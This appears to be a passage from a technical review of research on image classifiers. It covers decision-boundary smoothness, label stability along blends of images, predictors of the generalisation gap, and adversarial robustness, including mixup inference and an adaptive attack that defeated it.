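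Novak and colleagues measured smoothness at individual images. Their *Jacobian norm* combines the rates at which each class probability changes with small changes to each pixel. They trained 2,160 fully connected networks of many sizes until each classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly. The network that performed best on new images had the maximum number of parameters, about 10,000 times as many as the smallest network that could fit the data. Networks with a lower Jacobian norm tended to have a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. These results suggest that large networks can be smooth near images, but the networks also varied in depth, activation function and training method.

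The Jacobian norm can also change when no label does. With two labels, the slope of the probability is p(1 − p) times the slope of the logit lead, where p is the probability of the leading label and the lead is the gap between its logit and the other. If the lead is 2, multiplying all the logits by 5 raises it to 10 and makes its slope five times as steep, but p(1 − p) falls from 0.105 to 0.000045, so the slope of the probability falls by a factor of about 460. Every input keeps its label, so every mixing test gives the same result. If larger networks are just more confident, they may look smoother by this measure even though their labels are no more stable under mixing.

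Novak and colleagues also measured one MNIST network along closed curves through three training images. Both the Jacobian norm and the number of neuron switches were lower when the images showed the same digit than when they showed different ones. The researchers cautioned that this may not hold for more complex images, where blends of images from the same class may look less realistic.

### Distance to the nearest boundary

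In studies of the distance to the decision boundary, Von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026, *The Price of Robustness*) found that wider networks were more stable, while Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020, *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*) found that they were less stable. Both used "stability" to mean resistance to adversarial perturbations, which is different from keeping the same predicted label when inputs are mixed.

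Von Berg and colleagues trained convolutional networks and fully connected networks, the latter with four or eight hidden layers of 128 to 2,048 neurons each. They used ordinary training until each network was at least 99 per cent accurate on the training set. They then attacked test images and averaged the length of the smallest change that changed each image's predicted label. On CIFAR-10, this average rose with width and eventually levelled off. For the largest networks, sometimes no attack up to a length of 2 succeeded. These cases were recorded as 2, so the true increase may be greater.

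The eight-layer networks on MNIST did not fit the pattern at first, because stability fell with width among the narrower ones. Narrow networks had needed up to seven passes through the training data to reach 99 per cent accuracy, and the widest only two. The extra passes gave the narrow networks an advantage, because further training tends to increase the correct label's lead even after the network classifies an image correctly. When the researchers trained every network for seven passes, stability rose with width throughout.

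They also proved a limit on stability. Under certain assumptions about the data, a classifier that fits noisy training labels can have an average distance to the boundary of at most roughly

constant × √(p/(nd))

where p is the number of parameters, n the number of training examples and d the dimension of the input. Fitting the data and being stable therefore requires around nd parameters. For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million, though the relevant dimension may be smaller for photographs. Extra parameters raise the ceiling on stability, but a large network can still be far below it.

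Wu and colleagues trained 34-layer Wide ResNets of relative width 1, 5 and 10 using adversarial training, in which a network learns from images that an attacker has altered. Their main method, TRADES, adds a penalty for errors on ordinary images to a penalty for predictions that change under attack. A setting, here called β to avoid confusion with the mixing weight, controls the importance of the second penalty. They measured the share of CIFAR-10 test images whose predicted label stayed the same under an attack that could change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255.

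| Relative width | β | Accuracy on ordinary images | Labels unchanged under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.26% | 69.33% |
| 5 | 6 | 84.44% | 68.27% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.90% | 67.25% |
| 1 | 9 | 73.78% | 71.92% |
| 5 | 12 | 81.59% | 72.00% |
| 10 | 18 | 82.21% | 72.04% |
| 5 | 21 | 79.25% | 74.15% |

With β fixed at 6, wider networks were more accurate but kept fewer labels under attack. The middle three rows use the value of β that gave each width the highest accuracy on attacked images. With these settings, the three networks kept almost exactly the same share of labels.

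At a fixed β, the narrow network was more stable but less accurate. With β = 21, the network of width 5 was both more accurate and more stable than the network of width 1 with β = 6. A wider network could become even more stable with some loss of accuracy.

With an older form of adversarial training, wider networks kept the shared label for fewer mixed inputs, even at their best settings. The rate fell from 70.34 per cent at width 1 to 67.31 per cent at width 5 and 65.71 per cent at width 10. However, accuracy on ordinary images rose with width, from 74.04 to 83.95 and then 85.41 per cent.

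Wu and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the decline. They prove an upper bound on how steeply the loss can change near an input, and the bound grows with the square root of the network's width. The proof covers networks whose weights stay close to their random starting values, and the actual slope need not rise with the bound. They did measure steeper slopes in wider networks during adversarial training, though at the same β.

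The two studies also differ in design, stopping rule and measure. One averages distances, while the other counts the labels that a fixed attack leaves unchanged, and these scores can rank networks differently. Suppose four images lie at distances of 0.5, 0.5, 3 and 3 from the boundary in one network, and all at 1.2 in another. The first network has the larger average, 1.75 against 1.2, but an attack of length 1 flips half of its labels and none of the second network's. Von Berg and colleagues also measured an attack's length by ordinary straight-line distance, whereas Wu and colleagues limited the change to each pixel separately.

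The training objective is probably the most important difference, because changing β under TRADES removed the ranking by width. This remains an inference, since no experiment changed the objective while keeping the networks and measure the same. Neither study tested lines between images.

### A fair comparison

None of these studies varied only network width and reported how often the predicted label stayed the same along lines between the same ordinary photographs. The earlier loop test did not do this either, since its six ImageNet classifiers differed in design and were tested on different images. The following method allows a fairer comparison.

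1. Choose one design and change only its width. Include at least five widths, from networks too small to fit the training set to ones that fit it easily, and plot training error to locate the exact-fitting threshold. To study depth, train a separate set of networks with the width fixed.
2. Train every network on the same images with the same augmentation and number of passes. Use several random starts for each width, and save copies of the networks during training.
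3. Select held-out pairs that every network in the comparison classifies correctly, using each image only once.
4. Test all networks on the same blends, and report both label retention and whole-line retention.
5. Compare the networks at the end of training, then again at equal test accuracy, using the saved copies.

Width and depth need separate experiments because a network's size can mean its number of neurons or its number of weights. A network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and one with eight layers of 256 both have 2,048 hidden neurons, but the first has about 1.05 million weights between its hidden layers and the second has about 0.46 million. Doubling a network's width roughly quadruples the number of these weights, while doubling its depth roughly doubles it.

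A fixed training recipe can also favour one width, as β = 6 did in Wu and colleagues' experiments. If time allows, the tester should also tune the settings separately for each width, with equal effort, and report both sets of results. The choice between stopping after equal numbers of passes and stopping at equal training accuracy can also reverse a trend, as the MNIST results above show.

Finding common pairs is usually practical. Five widths with three random starts each give 15 networks. If each network is 90 per cent accurate and their errors are independent, all 15 will correctly classify the same 2,060 or so of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images (about 21 per cent), enough for about 1,000 pairs. Real networks tend to make mistakes on the same images, so more pairs will usually be available. Because the common pairs are easier than average, the tester should also report each network's score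 on all pairs whose two images it gives the same label.

Three random starts may be too few to detect a modest effect. Suppose three narrow networks keep 80, 82 and 84 per cent of labels, and three wide ones keep 83, 85 and 87 per cent. The average difference is 3 points, but its 95 per cent margin of error is about 4.5 points. With ten networks of each width and the same spread, the margin falls to about 1.9 points. Networks near the exact-fitting threshold may need even more runs, because Somepalli and colleagues found that the decision regions of such networks varied most from one run to the next.

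Matching the networks' accuracy usually means taking the wider one from an earlier stage of training, so the two differ in training time. The tester therefore also needs to compare them at the end of training. If the wider network keeps more labels in both comparisons, its advantage is unlikely to come from accuracy or training time alone. If the advantage disappears at equal accuracy, a smaller network that reached the wider network's accuracy by other means might keep its labels just as well.

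## What the scores say about test accuracy and attacks

Comparisons of hundreds of networks give some evidence that a network that keeps its predicted labels under mixing will also classify new images well. There is very little evidence that such a network will resist adversarial perturbations.

### A competition to predict test performance

Most of the evidence on test performance comes from a 2020 competition. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020) sets out its rules. Each entrant submitted a program that took a trained network and its training images and returned one number. The number was supposed to be larger for networks with a larger *generalisation gap*, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy.

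The networks in the competition classified their training images almost perfectly, so the gap between their training and test accuracy was close to their test error. The two can differ widely when training accuracy is lower. A network with 60 per cent training accuracy and 59 per cent test accuracy has a gap of 1 percentage point but a test error of 41 per cent.

The organisers scored each program by *conditional mutual information*:

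1. Take two networks from the same task, and note which has the larger number and which has the larger gap. Do this for every pair.
2. Work out how much knowing the order of the numbers reduces uncertainty about the order of the gaps. Divide by the original uncertainty, so that the result lies between 0 and 1. (Papers multiply it by 100.)
3. Repeat this within groups of networks that share one or more training or design settings, such as depth or batch size, and average over the groups.
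4. Keep the lowest result over all the choices of settings.

Useful measures can have low scores on this scale. If either network in a pair is equally likely to have the larger gap, step 2 gives these values:

| Pairs in the right order | Score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 2.9 |
| 70% | 11.9 |
| 80% | 27.8 |
| 90% | 53.1 |
| 100% | 100 |

Steps 3 and 4 penalise measures that reflect only how a network was set up. Suppose deeper networks have smaller gaps. A measure that counts layers would then do well overall, but would score zero among networks of equal depth. VC dimension, a classical measure of how much a network design can fit, depends only on the design, and Natekar and Sharma report a score of 0.00 for it on both tasks they give.

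Mutual information does not depend on the direction of a relationship, so a measure that put every pair in the wrong order would score 100. This affects at least one published result. Mouton and colleagues' patch count scored 3.25 on one task, but its rank correlation with the gap was −0.23, meaning that networks with more patches tended to have smaller gaps, the opposite of what they expected.

### How well the mixing scores did

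Schiff and colleagues tested their scores on the competition's 550 networks. The networks are divided into eight tasks, each with one type of network trained on one data set. The table compares three of their measures with two that Mouton and colleagues report.

| Data set and network | Same-class Gi-score | Midpoint accuracy | Both combined | Foreign-class coverage | Constrained margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
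| CIFAR-10, VGG | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 39.49 |
| CIFAR-10, NiN | 30.54 | 14.18 | 33.16 | 37.24 | 51.46 |
| SVHN, NiN | 41.75 | 22.75 | 38.08 | 27.64 | 51.98 |
| CINIC-10, with batch normalisation | 22.97 | 30.30 | 33.76 | 29.49 | 21.44 |
| CINIC-10, without | 11.46 | 19.51 | 20.33 | 22.61 | 4.93 |
| Oxford Flowers, NiN | 42.44 | 35.30 | 40.06 | 40.10 | 30.83 |
| Oxford Pets, NiN | 16.21 | 9.99 | 13.19 | 16.45 | 13.26 |
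| Fashion-MNIST, VGG | 5.10 | 7.75 | 10.30 | 9.99 | 13.48 |
| Average of all eight | 21.41 | 17.48 | 23.62 | 22.95 | 28.36 |

(All the networks are convolutional and have no skip connections. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CINIC-10 small photographs in ten classes.)

If the conversion above held exactly, the average scores of the first three measures would correspond to putting between 74 and 78 per cent of pairs in the right order. The true shares are probably somewhat higher, because the competition keeps the lowest of several results.

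The combined measure did best of the three, which suggests that the start and midpoint of the response curve carry different information. But its average of 23.62 was the highest among many combinations that Schiff and colleagues tried on the same tasks, so it probably overstates the measure's performance a little. Combining all their Gi-scores and Pal-scores gave only 14.32. They combine scores by finding the direction in which the two scores vary most across a set of networks, so a tester cannot apply the method to a single network.

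The Gi-score was also informative when images of different classes were blended, with an average result of 18.49. The same-class score therefore detects something that is not wholly specific to same-label pairs. Natekar and Sharma won the competition by multiplying the midpoint error by an index of how tightly each class clusters in a hidden layer. Their average was 21.43, almost the same as for the same-class Gi-score alone.

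Mouton and colleagues report separate averages for the four tasks that the organisers reserved for final testing. On those tasks, foreign-class coverage averaged 25.94 and the constrained margin, a measure based on the distance from training images to the decision boundary, averaged 27.26. The combined measure averaged 24.18, slightly below foreign-class coverage, although it averaged slightly higher than foreign-class coverage across all eight tasks. The 25.94 is not directly comparable with Schiff and colleagues' 23.62, which covers all eight tasks.

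The four mixing and patch measures in the table all failed on the VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10. The constrained margin scored 39.49 on these networks, so the gaps could be predicted from the networks and their training images. The same four measures worked for another design trained on CIFAR-10, so the dataset is unlikely to be the problem, although the organisers also used data augmentation for that design. No one seems to have explained the failure. Another measure from Schiff and colleagues, which averages the Pal-scores for same-class and different-class blends, scored 24.84 on the VGG networks but only 11.94 on average over all eight tasks.

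Mouton and colleagues also found a strong rank correlation (0.71) for these VGG networks when they measured foreign-class coverage in the last hidden layer instead of in pixel space. This result can hardly be about mixing, because decision regions are convex in that layer's output space, so blends of three same-label representations never reach a foreign class. The foreign-class regions they measured must lie outside the triangle of blends.

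### What a ranking can and cannot support

These results show that, within a family of networks that fit the same training data, better mixing scores correlate with smaller gaps. They don't provide a way to convert a label retention rate of 90 per cent into a test accuracy, or a reason to expect the ranking to hold between, for example, a convolutional network and a transformer.

A single comparison is also unreliable. If a measure ranks 78 per cent of pairs correctly, someone using it to choose between two networks will pick the worse one 22 per cent of the time. With 1,000 labelled held-out images, they could directly measure an accuracy of about 90 per cent to within 2 points. Mixing scores are therefore most useful for predicting test accuracy when no labelled images are left for testing.

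A high score does not guarantee good test accuracy, because a linear classifier keeps the label whenever one mixes two inputs with the same predicted label, however poor its test accuracy. The competition excluded most such cases by using only networks that had fitted their training data.

The results also don't show that making predictions more stable under mixing would improve test accuracy. The organisers wanted measures that were "causally informative", and comparing networks with the same settings removes one source of misleading correlation. But an unrecorded factor could still affect both the mixing score and the gap. A better test would change label retention directly and measure the effect on test accuracy. The within-class mixup experiment described earlier is the closest to this, but it raised accuracy slightly in some cases and lowered it slightly in others, and it did not measure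 retention. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of why their scores work.

Predictors of this kind can also become unreliable when the training method changes. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, examined measures computed from trained networks, such as the path norm, which summarises the size of the weights. They trained a ResNet-50 on Fashion-MNIST with two common optimisers at the same learning rate. The path norm was around 100,000 with one optimiser and around 0.1 with the other at the smallest training-set sizes, although the test errors were similar.

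Zhang and Louis proved that two training schedules can produce networks with identical predictions at every step but very different weights. Weight-based measures can then differ by orders of magnitude, while any score based only on predicted labels must be the same for both networks. Mixing scores, which Zhang and Louis did not test, should therefore avoid this particular problem. They can still be affected by training changes that alter the predictions on mixtures of images. A tester can check for this by changing one setting at a time, such as the optimiser or the learning rate, and seeing whether the score changes much more than the test error does.

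As recently as 2026, *Fourier fractal dimension to predict the generalization of deep neural networks* described a significant need for measures that track the generalization gap consistently across network designs and data sets without validation data.

### How a label can survive a long line and a tiny change can flip it

Suppose a classifier takes two numbers, x and y, and predicts label A wherever y is between −0.1 and 0.1. This region is a long, narrow strip, and it is convex, so every pair of inputs with label A passes the mixing test. For example, (−50, 0) and (50, 0) are 100 units apart, and every blend of them receives A. But every input in the strip is within 0.1 of the boundary. Adding 0.11 to y changes the label of both example inputs and of every blend of them.

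With thousands of input dimensions, most directions run nearly parallel to any given boundary. If a flat boundary is 1 unit away at its nearest point, a path at 60 degrees to the shortest route must travel 2 units to reach it. In 3,072 dimensions, a random direction typically has only about 1/55 of its length along the shortest route, so a path in that direction would need about 55 units to reach the boundary. Half of all random directions lead away from the boundary and never reach it.

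Real decision boundaries also curve. To find the 200 sensitive directions described earlier, Fawzi and colleagues located the point on the boundary nearest each of 100 training images, and the directions in which the boundary curved most strongly there. They then extracted the 200 directions that these images had most in common. The boundary was almost flat in most directions but curved strongly along the leading shared ones, even near images they had not used to find these directions. The most curved directions looked like small, localised patterns of stripes.

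In LeNet, only 0.10 of the length of a difference between two images lay within the 200 sensitive directions, compared with 0.25 for a random direction and 0.64 for an adversarial perturbation. The figure for a random direction is what we would expect by chance, since there are 3,072 input dimensions and the square root of 200/3,072 is about 0.25. Differences between images therefore lie less in the sensitive directions than chance would produce, while adversarial perturbations lie much more in them. A mixing test moves along differences between images, so it rarely tests the directions that an attacker would use.

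The curvature of the decision boundary can reveal some attacks. Fawzi and colleagues found that its average curvature was negative when they measured it from ordinary images and positive when they measured it from images with small adversarial perturbations. The sign changes because a perturbed image sits just across the boundary, and the sign of a surface's curvature depends on which side it is measured from.

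### Adding noise to natural and adversarial images

A mixing test checks predictions along a single line, but a tester can also measure how far the label holds in the region around a point. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Classification*, made many copies of an image with random noise added and counted how many kept the same label. Their *persistence* is the largest noise level up to which at least 70 per cent of the noisy copies keep the label. The noise level is the standard deviation of the change to each pixel value.

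Persistence can be large even when the boundary is close. If a single flat boundary is 1 unit away, the persistence is about 1.9. In 3,072 dimensions, noise at that level moves the image by about 106 units in total. Most random changes of that length would leave the label the same, even though a change of just over 1 unit directly toward the boundary would flip it.

Adversarial images had much less room around them than natural ones in the ImageNet networks that Bell and colleagues tested, using pictures of goldfinches:

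| Network | Natural images | Adversarial images |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.0155 | 0.0049 |
| VGG16 | 0.0146 | 0.0011 |

Persistence dropped sharply where the label changed along a straight line from an image of a goldfinch to an adversarial version that VGG16 labelled "indigo bunting". If the boundary there were flat, points at equal distances on either side would have equal persistence. The drop suggests that the boundary curves around the adversarial image, leaving it in a thin part of the "indigo bunting" region.

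The order reversed in the simplest MNIST networks, where adversarial images had higher persistence than natural ones. In one such network, with 86.89 per cent accuracy, persistence was 1.92 for natural images and 12.22 for adversarial ones. Fooling this network took such large changes that the altered images ended up deep inside the region of the new label. In a convolutional network with 99.22 per cent accuracy, persistence was 0.793 for natural images and 0.0929 for adversarial ones.

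Bell and colleagues also measured the angles at which lines crossed decision boundaries. Lines between two test images tended to cross at a slant, while lines from test images to adversarial ones crossed closer to a right angle. The slanted crossings are consistent with blends that run alongside a boundary for a long way before meeting it, if they meet it at all.

Measuring persistence at several blends along an unbroken line could supplement a mixing test by showing whether the line runs through a wide or narrow region. It would still not measure resistance to attack, because random noise, like a line to another image, can miss the few directions in which a small change would alter the prediction.

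### Mixing as a defence

Pang, Xu and Zhu (2019), in *Mixup Inference*, tried to use mixing as a defence against attacks. Their method blends the incoming image with several clean images, classifies each blend and averages the probabilities. One version uses clean images that share the incoming image's predicted label, and another uses images with other labels. They designed both for networks trained with mixup.

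They had two reasons to expect this to help. Blending shrinks the attacker's perturbation. If the incoming image has a 60 per cent share, a change of 8 brightness levels becomes 4.8. It also moves the perturbation onto a different picture, where it may not have the effect the attacker intended.

Consider a picture of a dog that an attacker has altered so that the network predicts "cat". Suppose that the network's probabilities change linearly along every line between clean images, and that blending removes the perturbation's effect completely. With ten classes and a 60 per cent share for the incoming image, the averaged probabilities are:

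| Clean images in the blends | "Dog" | "Cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted label (cats) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Other labels (anything but cats) | 0.64 | 0 |

Both versions recover the right answer, but blending with cats does so by a smaller margin. It would end in a tie if the perturbation still shifted 0.1 of the probability from "dog" to "cat", while blending with other labels could withstand a shift of about 0.32. However, blending with other labels also disturbs images that nobody has attacked. An untouched dog would get only 0.60 for "dog", whereas blending it with other dogs would leave its probability at 1.

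Pang and colleagues therefore mainly blended inputs with images of other labels to correct predictions, but found that same-label blending worked better for detecting attacks. Detection is in effect a mixing test on a single image. The defender blends the image with others of its predicted label and treats a large fall in that label's probability as a warning sign. In the ideal case, an untouched image keeps its full probability, while the altered dog image's probability of "cat" falls from 1 to 0.40.

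In an early test, Pang and colleagues used a CIFAR-10 network trained with both mixup and adversarial training. Blending inputs with images of other labels raised its accuracy under attack from 42.5 to 63.3 per cent, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary images from 89.7 to 84.2 per cent. The attacker in this test did not know that the defender would blend the images. Pang and colleagues also tried attacks that took the blending into account, and still found an improvement.

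In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) considered those attacks poorly suited to the defence and tested it again with one adapted to it. Accuracy fell to 43.9 per cent, only 1.4 points above that of the same network without blending, and they thought more effort would probably lower it further. Almost all of the apparent protection had depended on the attacker not taking the defence into account, and the defence still reduced accuracy on ordinary images.

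Tramèr and colleagues tested only the version that uses other labels, as the defence's designers advised, so their result does not directly cover same-label detection. Pang and colleagues' detection results come from tests against attackers who did not know about the defence, and the other-label version had also looked strong against such attackers. Until someone tests same-label detection against an attacker who knows about it, there is little reason to rely on it.
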